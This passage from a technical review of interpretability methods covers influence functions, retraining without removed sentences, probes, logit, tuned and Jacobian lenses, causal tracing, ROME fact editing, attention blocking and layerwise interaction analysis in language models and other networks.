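Other results agree with TrackStar's. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion weights. According to a summary by Sindlinger and colleagues, a document supporting the fact was among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

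These figures could mean that the models learned facts partly from text that doesn't state them, or that the methods missed the text that mattered. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to remove text from the training data and retrain the models.

### Models trained without the relevant sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues did this for both facts and grammar. For facts, they used 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, which consists of public-domain and openly licensed text, and 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia.

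The facts came from BEAR, a test of 7,731 relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The model chose among up to 60 answers, and a fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of it. Sindlinger and colleagues kept only facts whose two entities appeared together at least ten times, so that the models had a reasonable chance of learning them. This left 601 facts for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia.

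For each fact that the full model had learned, they removed every sentence naming both entities. If one of the entities had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences that named only that entity. They didn't do this for very common entities such as France because it would have removed a large part of the text.

The removal had a surprisingly small effect. Accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% on Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. The full model knew only 52 facts from Common Corpus and 261 from Wikipedia that the other model did not. The accuracy figures imply that the full models knew about 113 and 660 facts in total, so in both cases the other model still knew more than half of them.

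The models trained on less text also gained some facts. On Wikipedia, a net fall of 3.2 points is about 103 facts, so alongside the 261 losses there must have been about 160 gains. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing one answer can help with others. Without sentences about Warsaw, for example, a model is less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance differences between training runs may also contribute, but one run per condition isn't enough to tell how much. Chance could also explain some of the 261 losses, in which case the removed sentences weren't necessarily the source of those facts.

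The researchers then tested whether three influence methods (TrackStar, K-FAC and a simpler comparison of gradients) could find the removed sentences for the 52 and 261 facts that seemed to depend on them. The search covered all the relevant sentences plus 5 million others. Every fact had at least ten relevant sentences, so a perfect method could have filled its top ten results with them.

At best, 35% of the top ten sentences on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia named both entities in a fact. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. Sindlinger and colleagues looked more closely at K-FAC's results on Wikipedia and found that 66% of its top ten sentences named only one of the two entities, while 19% named both. For example, most of the influential sentences for the fact that Paris is the capital of France would mention only Paris or only France.

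Another 2% to 13%, depending on the relation, contained a phrase such as "capital of" without either entity, and 4% to 9% used such a phrase about a different country. About 22% of the sentences had no main verb, like the dateline "Buenos Aires, October 23." These categories overlap. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the datelines to the step that divides by the length of the gradient, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. The same step greatly improved Chang and colleagues' results, so while it removes long irrelevant passages, it may also rank short ones higher.

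### Whether relevant on average is enough

Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that influential examples are relevant on average, though often only indirectly. Their overall comparison supports this well. With most methods and kinds of text, the removed sentences favoured the right answer over a wrong one more strongly than other sentences did.

An average can hide many errors among the top-ranked sentences, the only ones a person tracing a fact would read. The conclusion also depends on a generous definition of relevance. A sentence that mentions Paris but not France may help a model learn that Paris is often the answer to questions about France, but it may also rank highly just because it shares a word with the query. Common names appear alone far more often than in the right pair, so a method that only roughly favors sentences with the right words would return many like this.

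The definition can also be too broad. A sentence can name both Paris and France without stating that Paris is the capital. The 35% and 26% therefore measure how often the methods found the right pair of names, which may be more often than they found the fact.

Over half of the known facts survived the removal of sentences naming both entities, which supports the idea that models learn facts partly from indirect evidence. But the filter may have missed some of those sentences because they used a different name or spelling. The models were also small, and Grosse and colleagues found that influence depends less on shared words as models grow.

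### Removing influential sentences that lack the pattern

A more direct test is to remove the sentences that look only indirectly relevant and see whether the model gets worse. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did this for 15 grammatical patterns by training 270 models with different groups of sentences removed. Each model had 67 million weights and learned from about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences.

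For each pattern, they used EK-FAC to rank the training sentences by how much they helped the model prefer a correct sentence to an incorrect one. They set aside all sentences that contained the pattern. From the rest, they removed the 60,000 most influential, about 2.5% of the text, and retrained the model from the same starting weights. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words. They tested the models on sentence pairs not used in the ranking.

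Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 patterns in each of five models with different starting weights. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing sentences chosen by BM25. When the influential sentences for one pattern were removed, accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points on that pattern but only 0.3 on another, so the sentences mainly helped the model with their own pattern.

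Many of the influential sentences shared part of the pattern's structure. For example, one rule covers which noun "themselves" refers to when a relative clause separates the two, as in "the patients who sold the couch didn't blame themselves". One influential sentence for this rule, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the reflexive pronoun but no relative clause. In the 11 patterns where Dai and colleagues could compare structure, the influential sentences met the pattern's structural conditions a median of 4.7 times as often as the random ones. The influential sentences were only slightly closer than the random ones to the test sentences in vocabulary.

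This is strong evidence that influence scores can identify useful text that a search for the pattern would miss. But it supports the scores only for a large group of sentences, not the rank of any one sentence. The largest losses were mostly on patterns that the models had barely learned. On one of these, a rule about questions, the original models were right only 31% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. For that rule, removing text may have changed a habit specific to the test's artificial sentences rather than damaged knowledge of grammar.

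The result may not carry over to facts. A grammatical rule applies to many sentences, so a sentence with half of the structure can plausibly teach half of the rule. A sentence that mentions Paris but not France teaches no comparable part of the fact that Paris is the capital of France. An equivalent experiment would remove the influential sentences that mention Paris but not France, retrain the model, and compare the result with removing random sentences of the same kind. If both removals damaged the model's knowledge of the fact equally, the influence scores would have been no more useful than a search for the word "Paris".

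## Following one fact through the layers of a language model

GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". For this prompt, a saliency map, LIME or SHAP would score every word, probably with high scores for "Space" and "Needle". An attention map would show how heavily one head in one layer weighted each earlier word while processing "downtown". An influence function would return a ranked list of training passages, and judging by the results of Sindlinger and colleagues, many would name the Space Needle or Seattle but not both. Breaking the influence scores down by layer would suggest in which layers more training on those passages would affect the answer.

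An analyst with all of this still wouldn't know at which layer "Seattle" became available, or which word's hidden state held it. To find out, researchers read the hidden states directly, or change them and see how the output changes.

### Probes and what their accuracy means

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 10 represents the city a landmark is in. She runs the model on many landmarks, saves the hidden state $h$ at the last token of each name, and trains a probe to predict the city:

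$$p(\text{city} \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The softmax turns scores into probabilities. Training changes only $W$ and $b$, and the language model stays fixed. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

A probe's high accuracy may partly reflect what the probe learned by itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed measuring this with control tasks. They gave each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The language model can't have learned random labels, so accuracy on this task shows how well the probe can memorise. A score of 95% on the real task is weak evidence about the model if the probe scores 90% on the control, but much stronger evidence if it scores 50%.

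A probe that passes this check still shows only that the information is decodable, not that the model uses it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) cite a review by Yonatan Belinkov for this distinction and illustrate it with an experiment. They showed pictures of simple objects to three models that process images and text, and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes on the hidden states recovered the colours, materials and number of the other objects almost perfectly, although the questions were not about them.

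### Reading a hidden state as words

A probe looks for a property that the researcher chose in advance. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no such choice and no training. It applies the model's own final scoring step to the hidden state $h_\ell$ after an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before scoring.

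The reading is accurate only if layer $\ell$ encodes words the same way as the last layer. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the rows of $W_U$ are (0, 1) for "Seattle" and (1, 0) for "Boston". If the state at layer 10 is (1, 0) and the later layers swap the two numbers, the logit lens gives "Boston" but the model outputs "Seattle". Such differences in encoding are a particular problem in early layers.

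The tuned lens, from Nora Belrose and co-authors in 2023, corrects for such changes by learning a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training makes these readings match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. In the example, $A_\ell$ would learn to swap the numbers and the lens would read "Seattle". But a trained map can also perform a step that the model hasn't performed yet. If the state at layer 5 only identifies the Space Needle, the map might learn to turn that into "Seattle", and the lookup would seem to happen earlier than it does.

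Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a third version in July 2026. The Jacobian lens, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaces the learned map with an average of the model's own derivatives:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

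The derivative measures how a small change to the hidden state at position $t$ would change the final hidden state at position $t'$, which is either $t$ or a later position. The average covers these positions in a thousand prompts. In the two-number example, $J_\ell$ is the swap. The lens works only for words that are single tokens, and its output is mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

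Averaging causes another distortion. In tests on Gemma-3-4B-it, *MicroLens* found that the Jacobian lens ranked a country first or second at the country's own position from layer 1 onwards, but the typical rank at layer 4 for words in its antonym and translation tasks was about 200th. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank worse, perhaps because their effects differ between contexts and partly cancel in the average.

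In the question about Dallas, the Jacobian lens detected Texas much earlier than the logit lens did. *MicroLens* describes the Jacobian lens's direction for a word as whatever the later layers usually turn into that word. An early reading of "Texas" may therefore mean that the model's internal state at "Dallas" will lead to Texas, rather than that the model has already finished looking it up.

Even a correct reading doesn't show that the model uses the word. Both lenses also decode Texas at the last word of the question, "is", shortly before they decode Austin there. *MicroLens* tested both positions by editing the hidden state to replace Texas with another U.S. state. Across 40 pairs of U.S. questions, the edit produced the other state's capital in 92% of pairs at the city's name, but in at most 8% at the last word. On the Dallas question, the edit at the last word made the model answer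 "California" rather than its capital, "Sacramento". A heatmap of decoded words would show Texas in both places, but the model works out the capital from the copy at "Dallas".

### Causal tracing in three runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a way to find which hidden states matter to a fact without first decoding them. Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt:

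1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one position and one layer, and let the later layers continue from there.

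If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ are the probabilities of the right answer in these runs, then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

Meng and colleagues applied this to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring only the hidden state after layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Hidden states at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the last layers, as expected, since the model computes its answer from them. The new finding was the effect in the middle layers, several words before the answer.

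They then restored the outputs of the feed-forward networks and attention heads separately. At the end of the subject's name, the feed-forward networks recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Next, they restored an early hidden state but kept the later feed-forward outputs at that position at their values from the corrupted run. The early state no longer had an effect, so its effect had come through those feed-forward networks. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer feed-forward networks take in a subject and produce facts about it, which attention later carries to the end of the prompt.

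The location is less precise than this summary suggests, for two reasons. Restoring one layer's feed-forward output did almost nothing, so the figure of 6.6 points comes from restoring ten layers at a time. Also, the last token of the name isn't always the important one. For "Windows Media Player", the model relied on the state at "Windows" to recall the manufacturer.

Meng and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, but the resulting maps were sensitive to local features and did not reveal the same overall pattern as causal tracing. The main difference is that causal tracing tests the effect of changing a whole hidden state, whereas integrated gradients adds up the effects of small changes.

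### Blocking attention between two positions

Causal tracing finds important states but doesn't show how information gets from "Needle" to the end of the prompt. Only attention moves information between positions, so Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked attention between chosen positions at chosen layers. They set the score for a connection to minus infinity before the head converted its scores into attention weights, which made that connection's weight zero. The remaining weights must still sum to 1, so blocking one source strengthens the others. If a head gave three words weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first would raise the others to 0.75 and 0.25.

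The experiment used about 1,200 facts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. It blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, to make it harder for information to get around a block. In the middle and upper layers, stopping the last position from attending to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Stopping it from attending to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect at earlier layers. The models seem to collect the relation ("is in downtown") first and information about the subject afterwards.

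To see what the subject's hidden state contained by then, Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to list its 50 top words. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, after removing common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward networks at the subject's position reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

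The right answer usually did not rank high among these words. For 68.2% of the facts, an attention layer brought the answer to the last position. In those cases, the answer ranked first in what attention added, but on average only about 1,000th in the subject's hidden state. Geva and colleagues therefore describe recall in three steps. Early feed-forward networks add many facts about the subject to the hidden state at the end of its name, the relation reaches the last position, and attention heads then pick out the fact that fits the relation.

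In this account, attention does more than copy information. In 30% of these steps in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. Some of the model's information about the Space Needle may therefore be in the attention weights, which makes it harder to assign the fact to one feed-forward network.

### Changing a fact where tracing found it

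Meng and colleagues tested their idea by changing the weights. Their method, ROME, treats the second matrix $W$ of a feed-forward network as a memory that turns a pattern for the subject, the key $k_*$, into a pattern for what the model knows about it, the value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they search for a new value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", then change the matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

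Here $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the change disturbs them as little as possible. With two-number patterns, suppose $W$ leaves every pattern as it is and $C$ is the identity matrix. Changing the value for the key (1, 0) to (0, 1) gives

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and still leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so an unrelated fact with that key would survive.

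In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This alone is weak evidence about storage, because ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%. Meng and colleagues gave more weight to a harder test, in which ROME's edits carried over to reworded prompts without changing the model's answers about similar subjects.

In 2023, Peter Hase and co-authors tested whether edits work best at the layers with the strongest traces, as they should if tracing finds where a fact is stored. They found that the traced layer was a poor guide to the best layer for editing, and that edits often succeeded in weights far from it.

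How ROME works makes this less surprising. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a model that isn't a transformer, notes that any linear transformation can be treated as a memory of this kind. An edit needs a matrix that receives a distinctive pattern for the Space Needle, and later layers that respond to what the matrix adds. Many layers may meet both conditions, whether or not the original fact came from them. A successful edit shows that the model can use a fact written into that layer, and a strong trace shows that the hidden state there carries something the answer needs. Neither result shows that the weights at that layer contain the fact, or that other layers don't.

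Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a closer match between tracing results and the best places to edit in models that generate text by filling in masked words in any order. As in ordinary language models, tracing pointed to early and middle feed-forward networks at the end of the subject's name, although the peaks were weaker. Edits worked best at the same position and in roughly the same layers. Park and Jo chose where to edit by trying the layers, not by following the trace.

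### Other architectures

Most of the early evidence came from GPT models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments on 17 models, using 100 facts that each model knew. In the GPT and LLaMA models they highlight, restoring early feed-forward outputs at the end of the subject's name helped most. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built from Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect.

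A second test gave a different result. Choe and colleagues restored a hidden state, then kept the output of either attention or the feed-forward network at its corrupted value. They did this in the layer where that component's effects were most concentrated. The table shows what share of the restoration's benefit was lost.

| Model | Attention kept corrupted | Feed-forward network kept corrupted |
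|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, attention mattered least in the models where it had seemed most important. In a third test, Choe and colleagues switched off five consecutive layers of attention and counted how many words related to the subject the model produced. Switching off early attention greatly reduced that number in the Qwen and DeepSeek models. They conclude that the second test understates attention, because information can bypass a blocked layer, and that Qwen models store many facts in early attention.

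Another explanation fits all three results. Early attention may combine the tokens of a name, so that the state at "Needle" also identifies "Space", while the feed-forward networks supply the facts. Restoring early attention would then restore the full name, and removing it would leave the feed-forward networks without the name they need to retrieve the facts. But corrupting attention would do little harm once the researchers had restored a hidden state that already contained the whole name. Choe and colleagues suggest that the way models split names into tokens may contribute to the difference. The pattern also doesn't follow model families neatly, since LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the third test too.

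Facts are harder to trace in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and sends each token to only a few of them. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, asked whether a fact depends on a particular expert. They added noise to the subject, restored the output of one layer's experts at the last position, and measured the change in the difference between the right answer's score and a wrong answer's score. They chose the layer and the expert using 128 facts and tested that choice on 128 others.

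In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer, restoring layer 44 raised the difference by 0.90, which multiplies the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by about 2.5. Restoring one expert alone raised the difference by 0.46, about half as much, but more than the other active experts in that layer did. Inserting the same expert's output from an unrelated fact did not raise the difference. Restoring the single expert never made the right answer the model's most probable answer.

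Mixtral-8x7B uses 2 of 8 experts. Restoring its layer 19 raised the difference by 0.46, but the selected expert contributed only 0.10 and did worse than the other active ones. The active pair outperformed randomly chosen pairs by an average of 0.30, so the effect in Mixtral came more from a combination of experts than from any single one. Both experiments concern the last position, where the model prepares its answer, so they don't show which experts first supplied the fact at the subject's name.

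### Several sets of layers for the same fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that a subject has to pass through before the model can answer. They used 2,000 facts for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

One of their examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first find the earliest layer after which the hidden state at the name needs no more processing. To do this, they copy the state from one layer into all later layers at the same position and check whether the model still answers "German". On average, this worked from about layer 5 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen.

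They then test which of the earlier layers the model can do without. They run the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and save the hidden states. Next, they start from Merkel's name before any layer has processed it, skip as many layers as possible, and fill the skipped layers with the states for Gates. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need Merkel's information in those layers. In their illustration, jumping straight to layer 5 fails, but jumping to layer 4 and then to layer 8 works.

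Most facts needed several layers. In Qwen, 79% of the sets of layers skipped at least one layer, but in LLaMA only 33% did, so most formed an unbroken run. The claim that recall uses non-adjacent layers is therefore much better supported for Qwen.

When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into deeper layers, they found a different working set for 80% of facts in LLaMA and 83% in Qwen. These alternatives ended on average at about layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the facts, the beginning of one set could be joined to the end of the other. Hochman and colleagues suggest that edits succeed wherever they interrupt a necessary step, which would explain why the best layer for editing a fact need not be the layer where it is stored.

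### What interventions can miss

Redundancy affects the test results. If two parts of the model can each supply "Seattle", as under the OR rule, removing one part at a time would suggest that neither matters, but causal tracing would suggest that both do, because restoring either one brings the answer back. If the model needs both parts, as under AND, the results are reversed. Disagreement between the two kinds of test can therefore help show how the parts combine, and a result from only one test is easy to misread.

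Some backups become active only after damage. Hochman and colleagues cite earlier work that found such attention heads and a "hydra effect", in which later layers compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. So if removing a part causes only a small drop, the model may normally rely on that part but have compensated for its loss.

The altered inputs may also be unlike anything the model receives in practice. Meng and colleagues added noise with three times the normal spread of the embeddings, which produces inputs that correspond to no real words. When they reduced the noise to the normal spread, the answer's probability hardly fell, leaving too little damage to trace. Hochman and colleagues avoided this by using a second real prompt, but a model that processes Merkel in some layers and Gates in others is still in a state that no text would produce.

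This can change the apparent location of a fact. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with Merkel's own earlier state instead of the states for Gates, the alternative sets in LLaMA ended at about layer 18 on average instead of layer 14, but the number of layers hardly changed. Hochman and colleagues suggest that conflicting information about Gates had forced the model to find the answer earlier. They say it is unclear whether a model ever uses these deeper layers for this purpose without interference.

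## Counting what each layer adds and drops

Probes and causal tracing usually start from a fact the researcher has chosen, such as the city a landmark is in. Cheng and colleagues tried to measure how a classifier's knowledge changes from layer to layer without choosing a fact first. They describe each layer's knowledge as a list of interactions, or joint effects of groups of inputs, and compare the lists. In several networks, early and middle layers built up interactions that the final output didn't use, and later layers removed them. But the lists depend on several of the researchers' choices, including the classifier they add to each layer.

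### Interactions among inputs

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" are positive only as a pair. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that a method that gives each word one score misses the joint effect, which an interaction assigns to the pair.

As in the Shapley formula, let $v(T)$ be the output when only the inputs in the group $T$ are present. The AND interaction of a group $S$ is

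$$I_{\text{and}}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

For two inputs, this is the output with both present, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the output with neither. It measures what the pair adds beyond the inputs' separate effects. The table applies the formula to three simple rules whose Shapley values are all 0.5.

| Group | $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | $x_1$ OR $x_2$ |
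|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | $1-0-0+0=1$ | $1-0.5-0.5+0=0$ | $1-1-1+0=-1$ |

Interactions therefore separate the three rules. The Shapley values can't, because they divide each interaction equally among its members.

The −1 for OR means a second input adds nothing once the first is present. To describe such cases more simply, Cheng and colleagues also use OR interactions, which take effect when any member of the group is present. The third rule then needs only one OR interaction, with a value of 1. The method splits the output for every masked input into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimizes the total size of all the interactions.

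Adding up the interactions that are active for a masked input always gives the network's output for that input. This is true of any function, even one that assigns a random number to each masked input, because there are at least as many interactions as masked inputs. Cheng and colleagues cite this property as evidence that interactions are faithful, but we learn something about the network only if a few interactions are enough to reproduce its outputs.

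The lists were short. For MNIST digits, Cheng and colleagues chose ten small patches per image, which allow about 2,000 AND and OR interactions. On average, only 21.8 were salient, meaning larger than 5% of the largest interaction found. For CIFAR-10 photographs, they chose 12 patches, and an average of 45.6 out of about 8,000 interactions were salient.

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proves that most interactions are negligible if a network meets three conditions: its high-order derivatives are zero, its confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible, and its confidence doesn't fall too far when part of the input is hidden. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to check whether a real network fully meets these conditions, and that the proof doesn't cover AND and OR interactions used together.

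### Comparing each layer with the last

The formula needs a single score, which a hidden state doesn't provide. Cheng and colleagues therefore keep the network fixed and train a linear classifier on each layer's hidden state to do the network's own task. If this classifier gives the correct class a probability $p^{(l)}$ at layer $l$, the output used to compute interactions is

$$v^{(l)} = \log \frac{p^{(l)}}{1-p^{(l)}}$$

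They mask every possible subset of the chosen inputs, run the network up to layer $l$, and compute the interactions from the classifier's outputs. They then compare each layer with the final layer, not with the adjacent layer. If an interaction has the same sign in both, the smaller of the two sizes counts as shared. Anything left over at layer $l$ counts as forgotten, and anything left over at the final layer counts as new.

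Suppose a network that recognises dogs has these interactions between pairs of patches:

| Pair | Middle layer | Final layer | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear and eye | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Grass and sky | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Nose and mouth | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The middle layer's interactions total 1.0, and so do the final layer's. The two layers share 0.6, so the middle layer's completeness is 60%. The final layer drops the other 0.4 of the middle layer's total, so the middle layer's redundancy is 40%. The final layer also has 0.4 in new interactions, but this comparison doesn't show which of the later layers supplied them. An analyst has to check where completeness rises to find out.

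Cheng and colleagues trained a seven-layer fully connected network and two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT to classify sentences from film reviews. They report that in most networks the early and middle layers learn the interactions behind the final output, along with many redundant ones that the later layers remove.

In their more detailed results, the removal of redundant interactions seems to depend on the network and the task. In BERT and DistilBERT, the early layers had few of the final interactions, the middle layers added them along with many redundant ones, and the later layers dropped the redundant ones. On both image datasets, ResNet-20's later layers also mainly dropped interactions. But on CIFAR-10, the fully connected network and VGG-11 gradually learned the final interactions without building up redundant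 ones. The fully connected network also learned few redundant interactions on two tabular datasets.

Most of the interactions that later layers dropped involved many inputs. Interactions among a few inputs were stronger, and different networks trained on the same task were more likely to share them. Cheng and colleagues infer that the later layers of ResNet-20 and the two language models remove patterns that would generalise poorly.

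### The added classifier

At a middle layer, the interactions describe the added classifier's output, and this classifier, like any probe, may use information that the network doesn't. If it recognised ships partly by the water around them, the method might count an interaction involving water as forgotten in the later layers, even if the network had never used the water.

Cheng and colleagues reply that this problem is central to their research, since they find that middle layers hold redundant features that later layers lose. But that finding relies on the same added classifiers, so it can't show whether the network ever used those features. Testing that would require intervening on the hidden state.

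The linear classifier was chosen to measure what a layer makes directly available for classification. It may be too simple to find everything in a hidden state, but it wasn't meant to extract everything a more powerful probe could.

### Masking a few chosen inputs

The baseline, the value that replaces a hidden input, can change which interactions appear. In the rule $x_1$ AND $x_2$, suppose the baseline for $x_2$ is 1. Hiding $x_2$ then has no effect, so the pair interaction falls from 1 to 0 and the whole effect is attributed to $x_1$. Cheng and colleagues replaced image patches with average values and words with a mask token. They acknowledge that such choices can introduce bias and cite a method for learning better baselines.

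Leaving an input out of the analysis has the same effect, because an input that is always present can't show up in an interaction. The researchers can't include every input, since each one added doubles the number of masked versions to run. Ten inputs need 1,024 runs, but the 64 patches of a CIFAR-10 image would need about 18 billion billion. The 12 patches they analysed cover less than a fifth of each photograph. They also used only 30 photographs, 100 digits and 50 ten-word sentences. A related paper, *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), states that when the unselected inputs stay visible, the interactions explain only the network's logic among the selected ones.

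### Small errors and large interactions

Computing an interaction among ten inputs requires adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, so small errors can add up. Cheng and colleagues therefore let the method adjust each output slightly before computing the interactions. Each adjustment can be up to 4% of the difference between the output for the full input and the output with all the chosen inputs hidden. A pair interaction uses four outputs, so the adjustments can change it by up to 16% of that difference, while a ten-way interaction can change by up to 41 times the difference. The results were nearly the same with limits of 3%, 4% and 5%, but that is a narrow range, tested on one network.

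The same problem affects Cheng and colleagues' finding that, when slight noise is added to the images, interactions among many inputs vary more relative to their size. They checked that the larger groups of patches weren't noisier in proportion to their content, but the formula can magnify errors even if the patches are equally noisy. If every output has an independent error of the same typical size, an interaction among six inputs has an error about 5.7 times that of a single input's effect. Some of the instability may therefore come from how the method defines an interaction.

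Kang and colleagues, who are outside the group, make a related criticism. They report that an earlier algorithm based on AND interactions failed in practice because describing a model with them amplifies noise. Their method, SPEX, uses a Fourier transform, whose terms depend on whether an odd or even number of inputs in a set are present and don't amplify noise in the same way. SPEX searches for the few large terms instead of trying every set, so it can handle about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. On long inputs, it predicted a language model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that give each input one score.

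The number of interactions also depends on the choice of description. Suppose a rule outputs 1 whenever an odd number of its ten inputs are present. Describing it with AND interactions takes all 1,023 possible groups of inputs, and the largest coefficient has a magnitude of 512. The Fourier description needs only one term and a constant. A rule that requires all ten inputs takes one AND interaction but 1,024 Fourier terms. A short list of terms therefore doesn't show that the network computes with those terms.

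Independent work by Kang and colleagues still supports the idea that few interactions matter. They found that a small number of terms, mostly involving few inputs, described the outputs of the models they tested. This suggests that the models respond to masking in a fairly simple way.

### Extensions to larger language models

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, applied the method to language models with up to 14 billion weights, including versions of Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4. They chose ten words or phrases from each of 100 sentences and explained the model's prediction of the next token. Across these models and several image and 3D-shape classifiers, the average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1. The 100 largest interactions reproduced almost all the variation in output over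 the masked inputs, with an $R^2$ of 0.997 (a perfect match is 1).

These results show that the method can summarise how a larger model responds to masking, but they cover only the final output, not what each layer adds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their fitting procedure encourages short lists and that AND and OR interactions aren't the only possible description. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) notes that ordinary prompts are still too long to analyse exhaustively, so researchers have to select words. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) plots interaction profiles by layer. The profiles change gradually with depth in Qwen3-4B and more unevenly in Llama 3.1 8B. They can confirm or contradict the earlier layerwise results only if both use the same definition of an interaction.

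Zhang and colleagues also tracked how interactions in VGG-16 changed during training. At first, interactions among many inputs weakened while those among a few inputs grew. Once the network began to overfit, interactions among many inputs grew again, although later layers sometimes removed such interactions.

Much of the evidence for treating interactions as a network's basic patterns comes from one group of researchers. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) describes their theory, which they developed over more than 30 papers. Independent researchers could test the layerwise result by repeating the analysis with other classifiers and baselines, and on untrained networks.

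### The information-bottleneck dispute

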